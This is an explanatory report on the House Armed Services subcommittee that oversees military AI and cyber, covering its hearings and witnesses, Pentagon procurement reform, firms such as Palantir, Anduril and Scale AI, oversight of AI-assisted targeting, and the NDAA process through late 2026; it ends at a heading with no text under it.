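# The House Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation and the Defense Technology Industry

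## What the subcommittee does and how the Pentagon buys technology

The US House Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (CITI) oversees military artificial intelligence, software, cyber policy and research. Since 2023 it has worked closely with newer, venture-backed suppliers, including Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI. Advocates of that relationship argue that it gets useful technology to the military sooner, while critics argue that it creates new dominant suppliers and sets aside questions of risk and ethics.

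### Origins, remit and members

CITI belongs to the House Armed Services Committee (the "full committee"), which oversees the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, or in the Trump administration's usage the Department of War). In February 2021, early in the 117th Congress, the full committee dissolved an older panel on intelligence and emerging threats and divided its work between two new ones. The committee expected the split to bring more attention to both fields, according to Defense One's *House Lawmakers Split Oversight of Cyber, Intel* (2021). Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, first chaired the technology panel, then called Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems. Republicans renamed it when they took the House in 2023 but kept the initials, and some publications still use the old name.

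The official statement of its remit from that first Congress, *Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems*, covers Pentagon policy and programs on artificial intelligence, cyber security, cyber operations and forces, information technology, and science and technology, except missile defense research. CITI's remit on purchasing is narrower than its reputation suggests. It extends to policy on acquiring software, the electromagnetic spectrum and electromagnetic warfare. The full committee keeps general purchasing policy, and other subcommittees oversee aircraft, ships and vehicles. A self-flying drone can therefore fall under two subcommittees, one for the autonomy software and another for the airframe.

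In the 119th Congress, which runs from January 2025 to January 2027, the subcommittee has ten Republicans and nine Democrats. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired it from 2023 until he left Congress in April 2024; he now runs Palantir's defense business. Don Bacon of Nebraska, a retired Air Force brigadier general, succeeded him. Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, has been the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) under both chairs.

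Gallagher set out an agenda at his first hearing, on 9 February 2023. He wanted to know which technologies mattered most for winning a future war and what kept the Pentagon from adopting them quickly, "particularly commercial technologies" (House Armed Services Committee, *The Future of War*, hearing transcript, 2023). He said that he, a conservative, and Khanna, a progressive, agreed that the department could do better at innovation. Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer and a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was the first witness to speak.

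### What it can and cannot do

The subcommittee can hold hearings, question officials and executives, and draft part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. Its draft for fiscal 2027, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, contains nearly sixty pages of bill language, which becomes law if both chambers keep it. The draft also contains "directive report language", in which the committee typically tells an official to brief it on a subject by a given date. Report language is not legally binding, but officials seldom ignore it because they will need the committee's goodwill the next year.

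CITI cannot award contracts or appropriate money. The NDAA authorizes programs and sums, but the Treasury pays out only what a separate appropriations act provides, and other committees write that act. A CITI provision can therefore become law without being funded. House appropriators released their own defense bill, worth about $1 trillion, in June 2026, as Insinna (2026) reported in *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*. Appropriators share some of CITI's impatience. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains of "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies".

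### From a witness's statement to a contracting officer

Suppose a software executive tells the subcommittee that the Army, Navy and Air Force each put the same product through a separate security review, that each review takes most of a year, and that the department should accept the first one. The statement goes into the hearing record, where it has no legal effect. Nothing more comes of it unless a member or staffer pursues it.

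To include an idea in the bill, staff turn it into statutory text and, in the spring, add it to the subcommittee's "print", its portion of the bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists seven prints, one from each subcommittee, alongside the "chairman's mark", the draft that the full committee's chair presents to members. The full committee then debates the mark and votes on amendments, many of them in bundles. Members can use these amendments to propose ideas that missed the print. The House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2026), a June 2026 bundle in CITI's area, included an amendment for a pilot program to evaluate commercially available tools that verify human authorization of consequential actions.

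The Rules Committee decides which further amendments the House may consider, and then the House votes. In 2026 the bill had more bipartisan support in committee than on the floor. MeriTalk reported that every Republican and several Democrats on the full Armed Services Committee backed it, while twelve Democrats opposed it. In July the House passed it by only 216 to 212, which *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) called a largely party-line vote.

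Meanwhile the Senate writes its own bill, which might contain nothing about security reviews. Negotiators for the two chambers have to settle every such difference, and they might keep the imagined provision intact, reduce it to a request for a study, or drop it. Real differences of this kind were unresolved in late 2026. CITI had proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, while the Senate text required an "AI bill of materials" for every AI product sold to the department, according to an expert quoted in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). Once both chambers pass the same text, it goes to the president. The previous year's bill became Public Law 119-60, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes its title on cyberspace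 matters, which includes a subtitle on artificial intelligence.

Even then, the Pentagon's chief information officer has to issue guidance, and lawyers may have to rewrite a regulation, before the executive's proposal reaches a contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign for the government. If the Navy has cleared a product, the officer may then consider it without waiting for the Army to clear it again, but has no duty to buy it. The change helps rivals that already hold a clearance as much as it helps the company that testified, but it does less for newcomers without one. Any mistakes in a careless Navy review also carry over to the other services.

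### The ordinary way of buying, and the valley of death

A traditional purchase begins with a requirement, a document in which a military service describes the capability it needs. The service puts the program into its budget, which planners start drafting about two years before the money arrives. A program office then invites bids, companies compete, losers may protest, and the winner develops the system. Test and evaluation checks that the system works as required and stays within its limits, both before full production and while the system is in use. A program with an approved requirement and its own place in the budget is called a "program of record", and these programs get the large, steady sums. This sequence makes sense for an aircraft carrier, but software can go through several versions before the first budget year begins.

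Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the subcommittee at the 2023 hearing that Ukraine had needed to fire Harpoon anti-ship missiles from land, but no program of record existed for a land-based launcher. The Ukrainians improvised one in two months with Boeing, the Danish Army and the US Navy. Taiwan had won approval for a similar system in 2020 and expected delivery in 2027 or 2028. The comparison is a little unfair, since Taiwan was waiting for a new design and Ukraine was at war, but it does show that the process can add years. It is weaker evidence that new companies would solve the problem, because the fast supplier was Boeing, a prime contractor, which is one of the large established firms that hold major weapons contracts directly with the government.

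The Pentagon has created alternatives to its ordinary purchasing process. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), set up in 2015, buys prototypes from commercial companies, often through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual regulations. If the company won its prototype agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds, the department may award a production deal without holding another competition. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the Pentagon's shared data and AI programs, also buys software.

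A prototype agreement may not lead to a production contract, even if the trial succeeds. A firm might finish a successful trial in March and find that no service has put the product into next year's budget, because nobody knew two years ago that it would work. The research money that paid for the trial generally cannot pay for production in quantity. The firm must then keep its engineers employed for a year or two on investors' cash while it looks for a program office willing to ask for funds. This gap between a successful prototype and a funded production contract is called the "valley of death", and many new suppliers fail in it. Some of these failures are justified, because a product can impress visitors in a demonstration without meeting a need that any service would pay to meet. Advocates of acquisition reform, meaning changes to how the department sets requirements, chooses suppliers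 and buys, are concerned with the other failures. Congress made large changes to acquisition in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which the Senate Armed Services Committee calls "generational acquisition reform".

The form of the contract matters as much as the route to it. Under a cost-plus contract the government repays the supplier's allowable costs and adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract it pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs. Suppose both sides expect a job to cost $100 million, with $8 million on top for the supplier:

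| Actual cost | Cost-plus, fixed fee of $8 million | Fixed price of $108 million |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million | Government pays $88 million; supplier earns $8 million | Government pays $108 million; supplier earns $28 million |
| $100 million | Government pays $108 million; supplier earns $8 million | Government pays $108 million; supplier earns $8 million |
| $130 million | Government pays $138 million; supplier earns $8 million | Government pays $108 million; supplier loses $22 million |

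Cost-plus contracts suit work too uncertain for a company to reasonably quote a fixed price, but they give the supplier little reason to economize and require government-approved accounting that young companies rarely have. Defense technology firms, the newer suppliers built around software or autonomy, prefer to develop a product with investors' money and sell it finished at a fixed price, so the taxpayer does not pay for overruns. Fixed prices can shift substantial risk to the seller. Boeing, for example, has lost more than $7 billion on its fixed-price contract to develop the KC-46 tanker. Buyers can still overpay, because sellers of commercial products generally do not have to provide certified cost data, and officials may be unable to tell whether a profit margin is excessive. A low initial price also does not protect the buyer once the software has become difficult to replace.

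### Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI

Palantir, founded in 2003, sells software that pulls scattered data into one system for analysts and commanders. Its early backers included In-Q-Tel, the venture fund that serves the CIA, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder. It is the oldest and most established of the three firms and has traded publicly since 2020. The military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to sift intelligence and identify possible targets. In August 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts into a single agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's products over ten years.

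Anduril makes drones, surveillance towers, counter-drone weapons and Lattice, the software that links them. Palmer Luckey, who had founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, started it in 2017 with several former Palantir employees. Its investors included Andreessen Horowitz and Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund. In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to build the first uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside its fighters. Investors valued the company at $30.5 billion in June 2025.

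Scale AI began in 2016 as a supplier of labeled data, the annotated images and text used to train AI models. Accel, Index Ventures and Founders Fund were early investors. Scale has prepared data for the Pentagon, worked on tests of large language models for the CDAO, and led Thunderforge, a DIU project that applies AI to military planning. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's AI work but kept a seat on Scale's board.

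### What the November 2026 election changes

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026 and will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). They take control of Congress, and with it the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Adam Smith of Washington, who chaired the full committee from 2019 to 2023, is set to chair it again.

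The House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026), published the day after the vote, promises scrutiny of "sweetheart deals and favoritism" and of contracts awarded to private companies, though it names no company. Smith also wants to bring back a subcommittee for oversight and investigations, which could examine such contracts. But the statement also supports continued bipartisan work on acquisition reform, and Smith voted for the fiscal 2027 bill in committee. This suggests that individual deals will meet more resistance in 2027 than the purchasing reforms will.

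Congress may pass the fiscal 2027 NDAA before the new majority takes office. Starks reported on 4 November that Republicans hoped to finish it in the lame-duck session. If they fail, the bill, including CITI's provisions, will expire when the old Congress ends.

CITI will need a new chair in any case, because Bacon did not seek re-election. Khanna is the most likely successor, since a ranking member usually becomes chair when the majority changes hands, but the party had not announced a choice by early December. Khanna is also ranking member of the House's select committee on China (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Khanna Seek Answers on Air Force Changes*, 2026) and could prefer to lead that panel if the House renews it. Holding both jobs is possible, as Gallagher did in 2023. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts, listed next after Khanna among CITI's Democrats, gave up the House seat for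 an unsuccessful Senate run and so cannot take the post.

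## Who testifies, and how hearings treat risk and ethics

The next chair will invite most of the witnesses to CITI's hearings, and so largely decide whose account of military AI enters the public record. The subcommittee held at least sixteen public hearings between February 2023 and May 2026. A count of confirmed witnesses by employer covers eleven of those hearings.

| Type of witness | Appearances | Who |
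|---|---|---|
| Government officials | 18 | Heads of DIU, CDAO, Cyber Command and other Pentagon offices |
| Defense technology firms | 3 | Christian Brose and Brian Schimpf (Anduril), Alexandr Wang (Scale AI) |
| Think tanks | 2 | Mark Montgomery (Foundation for Defense of Democracies), Klon Kitchen (American Enterprise Institute) |
| Prime contractors | 1 | James Taiclet (Lockheed Martin) |
| Other AI vendors | 1 | Haniyeh Mahmoudian (DataRobot), in a personal capacity |
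| Academics | 0 | |
| Civil society groups | 0 | |

The two zeros are the least certain figures because the count lacks names for five hearings, all in 2023. Three of those dealt with Pentagon programs, so the witnesses were probably officials. The other two had outside witnesses. One concerned Replicator, a program to field large numbers of cheap drones, and its title in the House Armed Services Committee's *Past Committee Activity* includes "Outside Perspectives". The other, in December, had three witnesses, whom Defense One's *The defense industrial base is 'in crisis,' expert tells Hill panel* (2023) describes as experts. An academic or a critic of the industry could have sat on either panel. The count also lacks one witness from September 2023 and possibly others from the first hearing that February.

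All seven confirmed witnesses from outside government testified in 2023. Every confirmed witness since then has been an official, starting with the three whom NTD's *House Armed Services Committee’s Hearing on Technology, AI* (2024) lists for a March 2024 session. Officials now make much of the industry's case themselves. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told the subcommittee that many new suppliers sell only to the military, and that it would be "tough to sustain the defense tech industry" unless the Pentagon committed to buy from them over several years (Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, a transcript). Members can question officials about such a policy, but when no company testifies they cannot question the businesses that benefit from it.

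No confirmed CITI witness came from Palantir, but witness names from 2023 are missing, so a Palantir representative may have testified that year. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon May Be Slow to Paradigm Shift in AI Driven Weapons* reported that the company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, called for faster purchasing at a hearing in Silicon Valley on 16 September 2024. The official record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Fielding Technology and Innovation* (2024), shows that this was a hearing of the full committee.

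Gallagher did not fully control the balance between old and new suppliers among witnesses. Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, and Taiclet, Lockheed Martin's, both testified on 20 September 2023, but other large contractors declined. Gallagher and Khanna criticized the absent companies at the hearing, according to Defense Daily's *Gallagher, Khanna Call Out Corporate Refusal to Testify on Defense Innovation*. The low number of witnesses from prime contractors is therefore partly the companies' own choice. Their absence also did them little harm, since they have many other ways to reach Congress.

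### The hearing of 18 July 2023

CITI devoted a July 2023 hearing to AI on the battlefield, with Wang, Kitchen and Mahmoudian as witnesses. Gallagher opened by saying that AI could make war more destructive, that it could keep soldiers out of danger, or that the machines might "go beyond our ability to control them" (House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024)). He banned jargon and asked for a discussion that an average American could follow.

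Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, brought a five-part plan called "AI Overmatch". Most of it overlapped with work that Wang described in the same testimony:

| What Wang asked for | Related Scale AI business |
|---|---|
| More government spending on AI | No particular product |
| A central store of military data, prepared for use by AI | A "data engine" that annotates and prepares data for the government |
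| Test and evaluation of AI systems | A platform for evaluating large language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference |
| New "pathfinder" projects, the first since Project Maven in 2017 | Donovan, a decision-support platform, and data work for the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle |
| AI training for the Pentagon's workforce | Earlier training work with the department, and an AI center in St. Louis with more than 300 jobs |

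The match is closest for data and testing, and looser for the pathfinder projects, which any AI supplier might have won. A company's interest in a proposal does not make the proposal wrong. Wang told Khanna that consumer models had been trained on essentially no military data and would therefore do poorly on military problems. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but looks weaker now. Michael said that by May 2026, 1.4 million people in the department had used commercial AI models through a platform called GenAI.mil. But a general model that helps with office work may still need military data to recognize a missile launcher.

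Wang offered little evidence that the U.S. military has a data advantage over China's. He told members six times that the Pentagon generates 22 terabytes of data a day and said that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) generates far less, but he gave no figure for the PLA. Twenty-two terabytes would have fit on one of the largest hard drives then on sale, so either the figure excluded most of what the military's sensors record or the advantage was smaller than it sounded.

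Nobody challenged the figure, and members asked Wang for help. Bill Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked how the Pentagon could buy AI faster. Wang recommended expanding the quick purchasing programs at CDAO and DIU, both of which already worked with Scale, and agreed to send more ideas. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, asked Wang to keep working with the subcommittee on the principles of a testing regime. Wang replied in writing that he looked forward to helping build a "comprehensive, risk-based" framework. Scale's technical knowledge was a good reason to consult it, but a company that sells both AI and tests of AI has a stake in who does the testing and how hard the tests are to pass, and the panel included no independent tester.

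Mahmoudian was the only ethicist there. She worked for DataRobot, which sells AI software, but testified as an individual. Her background was in machine learning and bias, and when Keating asked about procurement, she cautioned that the "military is not my area of expertise". Her written statement, *Testimony of Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Global AI Ethicist* (2023), argues that developers have often treated ethics as secondary and harmed vulnerable people as a result. It recommends that the Pentagon set clear lines of responsibility, monitor AI systems continuously, and train the people who use them. It also recommends faster purchasing, because long delays can leave the military with obsolete tools. The statement mentions lethal operations only briefly and does not discuss Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons.

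At the end of the hearing, Gallagher placed three essays in the record. One, by Jared Cohen, was about countries that might side with either the United States or China. Wang's essay, *The AI War and How to Win It*, warned that the American "operating model will result in ruin". *Why AI Will Save the World*, by Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm had invested in Anduril, argued that AI's greatest risk was Chinese dominance of it. No member added a critic's reply, though any of them could have.

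### Does China spend three times as much, or ten?

Khanna said in his opening remarks that China devoted almost ten times as large a share of its military budget to AI as the United States did. Wang said China was spending three times as much on AI as the US government, and later applied the same multiple to military AI alone. He also said the PLA spent 1 to 2 percent of its budget on AI and the Pentagon 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

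A ratio of three and a ratio of ten can both be right, because the American military budget was much larger. China announced a defense budget of about $225 billion for 2023, while the NDAA for fiscal 2023 authorized about $817 billion for the Pentagon. At the bottom of Wang's ranges, the sums are:

- China: 1% × $225 billion = $2.25 billion
- United States: 0.1% × $817 billion = $0.82 billion

China's share is then ten times the American one, while its spending in dollars is about 2.75 times as large. The ratios are the same at the top of each range. But the two countries may be at different ends of their ranges. If China spent 1 percent and the United States 0.2 percent, China would spend only about 40 percent more. With 2 percent and 0.1 percent, China would spend five and a half times as much.

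The claims are arithmetically consistent with each other, but Wang cited no source for the percentages at the hearing, and the best-known independent estimate points to a smaller gap. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 to estimate, in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2024, so on those figures the two militaries were spending similar amounts.

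That comparison is also rough, because the years differ, the Georgetown figure is a minimum, and Chinese spending may have risen quickly after 2020. Public figures also omit classified programs, and budget analysts disagree about whether to count, say, a drone's navigation software as AI. A researcher at CNAS, a Washington think tank, told a congressional commission that China's military uses of AI are "still shrouded in secrecy" (*Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, 2024). A Chinese lead of three to one is possible, but Wang did not establish it.

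Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, pointed out that the comparison left out private American investment. Wang agreed that this was an "incredible sum" but said that military applications still lagged. Otherwise the numbers went unchallenged. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, soon repeated both figures as a premise for her question, and Time reported that Wang had "noted" the threefold gap, as if it were an established fact.

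### What members asked about risk in 2023

Members raised risk repeatedly that morning. Gallagher asked whether the Pentagon's ethical principles could become a foundation for guardrails shared with allies. Wang said the principles were "great" and that the remaining task was to test every system against them. Slotkin was less impressed, calling them "real top-level stuff", and asked for the worst case over the next decade. Kitchen described a more efficient enemy, especially in logistics. Wang cited Chinese drone swarms and radar jamming, then added that he worried about the US deploying AI without proper guardrails.

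Other answers also returned to competition. Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, asked Mahmoudian which risks the committee should know about, and she replied that the United States might fall behind in research. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether the world needed a treaty. Mahmoudian agreed that governments should work together, but Kim's time ran out before anyone discussed what a treaty would prohibit.

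Khanna asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, which Elon Musk had told him was five or six years away. All three witnesses played down the forecast, and Wang suggested that such predictions often distract from more immediate matters. Only Mahmoudian recommended a response to the risk, which was to fund safety research alongside research on capabilities. She also gave the clearest answer of the day on lethal force: "we do not want the AI to make the decision". Gaetz objected that human oversight would limit how widely the military could deploy AI. She replied that standard procedures make wider deployment easier because officials can apply them to each new system.

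Kitchen was the most direct about the tradeoff. He said guardrails mattered, but that the government should manage the dangers rather than wait to solve them before it began.

CITI did consider risk in 2023, and its members asked good questions about lethal force, but the panel had no one who could answer them in detail. Two of the three witnesses worked for companies that sold AI, the third thought delay was the larger danger, and none specialized in the law of war or arms control.

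### Target selection and Directive 3000.09

In May 2026, Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, told the subcommittee that the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. "What once took days now takes seconds," he said. That is about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Many people can review targets at once, so this rate does not show how long reviewers spent on each target, and Stanley did not say. He also did not say how many targets the software had suggested or how often it was wrong.

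Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who does not sit on CITI, asked the last questions of the afternoon. As she described it, Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires rigorous testing, and extra review by senior officials for weapons that operate without human supervision. But the directive applies to individual weapon systems, and Maven is used earlier, to help staff find and classify possible targets.

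The directive covers a drone that picks out a truck and attacks it without further orders. Software might instead scan thousands of images and list 200 buildings as probable weapons depots. If an officer approves the list and pilots drop ordinary bombs, the directive's special review does not apply, because no autonomous weapon was used. The software can still heavily influence who is killed if it mistakes a school for a depot and the officer has little time to check.

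Jacobs asked which policy ensured human responsibility in such cases. Stanley said that several did, and that they predated AI and held commanders responsible, but he did not name any. When she asked why AI used in operational decisions had no equivalent of the directive, he said his office viewed AI like "any other technology" and referred her to the Pentagon's policy staff. When asked whether the department might weaken the directive, Michael said that another office was responsible for it and that he was not involved in any change, but he would not promise that there would be none. Stanley again deferred to other offices on preventing civilian harm.

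Jacobs then asked whether the officials considered civilian harm at all when they chose AI tools. "Every day," Stanley replied. He argued that AI and people each make mistakes when working alone, but together they can make faster, better decisions and reduce unintended damage.

This defense has some merit. The law of war applies to a strike however a commander found the target, and software might detect a civilian building that a tired analyst would miss. Stanley had told members earlier that analysts in Iraq and Afghanistan spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. But he offered no error rates to show whether Maven reduces mistakes. Speed could also undo any benefit if officers approve suggestions faster than they can examine them. As for the referrals, Michael and Stanley were right that they did not run the policy office, but CITI could have invited someone who did.

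Jacobs was the only one of eleven questioners to raise targeting or civilian harm. Four members used part of their time to promote innovation hubs or secure facilities in their home states. Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, entered into the record an article by the retired general David Petraeus, who warned that the military was buying drones without working out how to command them in large, coordinated groups. Owen West, DIU's director, agreed that the services needed a common doctrine and said work was under way. Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked about the ethical guidelines that Congress had required for biotechnology, and Michael did not know their status. Khanna questioned Michael closely about shares in xAI, Musk's AI company.

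In May 2025, subcommittee members of both parties protested the unexplained firing of General Timothy Haugh, the head of Cyber Command, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Worried by CYBERCOM Firings, Lawmakers Dig Into Hiring Challenges* reported. Members have not protested AI targeting in a similar way at any confirmed hearing. The fiscal 2027 defense bill partly addresses concern about human control through the amendment for a pilot program on tools that verify human authorization, but that program would not extend Directive 3000.09 to software like Maven.

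The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, raised the related question of whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its product. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web recounted in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The dispute was already public when CITI met in May. Michael told members that the department had recently signed agreements with "virtually all" leading American AI companies to put their systems on classified networks. Nobody mentioned Anthropic or asked what limits the agreements contained. Members may have pursued the matter in letters or closed briefings, but at this public hearing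 they did not raise it with the officials responsible for buying military AI.

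## From company proposals to purchasing law

Company executives gave Congress much more detailed advice on how the Pentagon should buy technology than on what limits it should set. Congress and the Pentagon have adopted measures that resemble several of the executives' requests, though CITI drafted few of those measures and some are older than the testimony.

### What the companies asked for

Anduril wanted more competition on terms that suited it. Schimpf (2023), in *Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence*, asked the Pentagon to compare working products in "bake-offs" instead of judging written proposals. Each contest would lead quickly to a production contract, and large programs would often reopen to new bidders. Companies would develop products "on our own dime", and the military would buy them in quantity. Schimpf said that new firms could get money for prototypes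 more easily than ever, so Congress should now focus on production.

This model spares taxpayers the cost of overruns but favors companies with rich investors. Anduril had raised more than $2 billion by then, so it could afford to finish a product before finding a buyer, which a small engineering firm usually cannot do.

Lockheed Martin's James Taiclet made three different requests at the same hearing, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence* (2024). He wanted advance investment so that factories could raise output in an emergency to two standard deviations above the peacetime average. A plant averaging 100 missiles a month with a standard deviation of 15, for example, would need capacity for 130. He also asked for common technical standards, so that different companies' products work together, and for simpler foreign sales.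 Unlike Schimpf's plan, these requests would not expose Lockheed's existing programs to new bidders. The third witness, Richard Jenkins of Saildrone, which makes uncrewed sea vessels, preferred to keep ownership of the vessels and sell the military the data they collected.

Schimpf had said that "tinkering" with the old system would fail. At the full committee's Silicon Valley hearing a year later, Palantir's Shyam Sankar argued instead that the government mostly needed to use powers it already had (Sankar, 2024). He said officials should buy commercial software before trying to build their own, and use cost-plus contracts only as a last resort. He was asking Congress to enforce a preference for commercial products that had been in federal law since 1994. Palantir had won a lawsuit against the Army over that preference in 2016.

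Some of Sankar's other requests were more ambitious. He asked that the combatant commands, which run military operations in regions such as the Pacific, get their own purchasing money, starting with "even 5%" of the budget. If he meant the whole Pentagon budget, that would have been more than $40 billion a year. He also asked Congress to pay for more people to use Palantir's own Maven Smart System.

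### Which requests became policy

| Request | Closest match | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help moving prototypes into production (Anduril) | APFIT, section 834 of the fiscal 2022 NDAA | Congress | More than $800 million for 32 projects in a year |
| Product contests that end in orders (Anduril) | Drone Dominance, begun in 2025 | The Pentagon | 30,000 drones ordered after the first contest |
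| Commercial products first (Palantir) | Fiscal 2026 NDAA | Both Armed Services Committees | A stronger preference for commercial products |
| More users for Maven (Palantir) | Fiscal 2027 budget request | The Pentagon | More than $1.5 billion requested |

Schimpf's testimony cannot have inspired the two measures Schimpf praised, because both predated the hearing. One was APFIT, a fund that helps the Pentagon buy products that are ready for production. Congress had created it in December 2021. The other was section 851 of the House's fiscal 2024 bill, which proposed a series of rapid competitions. The House had passed that bill two months before the hearing. The testimony might have helped to defend section 851 in negotiations with the Senate, and earlier private conversations might have inspired the section.

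A provision's section number is a clue to who was responsible for it. Sections in the 800s belong to the NDAA's title on acquisition policy, which the full committee handles rather than CITI. APFIT and the rapid competitions are both in that title. So is section 833 of the House's fiscal 2025 bill, on buying autonomous aircraft. The president of Shield AI, which makes software to fly such aircraft, praised that section at the 2024 hearing. CITI's members can propose acquisition provisions as amendments in the full committee, but the subcommittee's own print does not normally include them.

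APFIT also shows how much purchasing authority depends on funding. Michael (2026), in *On Science and Technology Posture*, told CITI that the fund had awarded more than $800 million over the previous year, an average of about $25 million a project. It had awarded only a little over $1 billion since it began. The legal authority was more than four years old, but the big increase came after President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law gave the fund $1 billion. At the 2024 hearing, as the House Armed Services Committee recorded, Adam Smith had warned that flexible authority does not help officials if Congress appropriates "down to the last penny" and restricts their ability to move funds.

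The Pentagon could do some of what Palantir wanted without a new law. Sankar had complained that officials neglected faster purchasing methods, including other transaction agreements and a special pathway for software. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to use both by default for software.

A law's resemblance to a company's request does not prove that the company influenced it. Companies and lawmakers often read the same reports and complain about the same delays. Smith said that Congress had granted much of the Pentagon's flexibility while Mac Thornberry chaired the full committee, from 2015 to 2019. Even shared wording can come from elsewhere. Sankar's statement uses the phrase "Freedom's Forge", and three months later Senator Roger Wicker published a reform plan called *Restoring Freedom's Forge*. Both probably borrowed the title of a 2012 book about American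 industry in the Second World War.

The bills also include proposals from critics of the industry. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigns against waste in military contracting, sent Congress eight sets of recommendations for fiscal 2027. POGO (2026) reports notable progress on six of them. For example, Section 1892 of the House bill contains two of the three changes the group wanted in the law on programs that exceed their budgets. A match between a proposal and a bill does not prove that the group behind the proposal influenced the bill.

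### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The largest changes came from the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees. In June 2025, nine months after the Silicon Valley hearing, full committee chair Mike Rogers and Smith introduced the SPEED Act, which aimed to cut the time to approve a military requirement from more than two years to 150 days or less. Senate committee chair Wicker had introduced the FoRGED Act, which would repeal many old purchasing rules and widen the preference for commercial products. By mid-July both committees had approved defense bills (Shane, 2025, *House panel advances DOD policy bill with sweeping acquisition reforms*).

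The fiscal 2026 NDAA, which Trump signed in December 2025, combined parts of both proposals. It put related programs under "portfolio acquisition executives", who have more freedom to make tradeoffs among them. It also strengthened the preference for commercial products and exempted newer suppliers from some accounting rules. For other negotiated contracts, it raised the threshold for requiring certified cost data from $2.5 million to $10 million. The higher threshold may help prime contractors more than Palantir, since sellers of commercial products were already largely exempt.

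*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the proposals for fiscal 2027 as more modest. The House bill is friendlier to industry. Section 803 would limit the contract clauses that apply to commercial products, and section 877 would push the Pentagon to carry out the previous year's commercial reforms faster. The Senate bill is more cautious. Its section 814 would restrict the Pentagon's central capability for handling commercial items until the department has better guidance and standards. This matters because the exemption from certifying costs depends on a product counting as commercial.

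Both bills would also make "government purpose rights" the default, which many suppliers dislike. The Pentagon could then give a supplier's technical data to another company for government work such as repairs. A different version of this measure failed the year before. According to Field, the Senate's new version is narrower than the House's and does not address how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors.

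None of these fiscal 2027 provisions was law by early December 2026. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 on taking up its own version, which was not enough to begin debate. According to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026), Democrats blocked it because of the war with Iran, not its purchasing rules. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward passing the NDAA together with a measure to keep the government open after 11 December. Thune said the defense bill had "come together", but *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported continuing uncertainty about military funding and limits on operations against Iran.

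### Are newcomers delivering?

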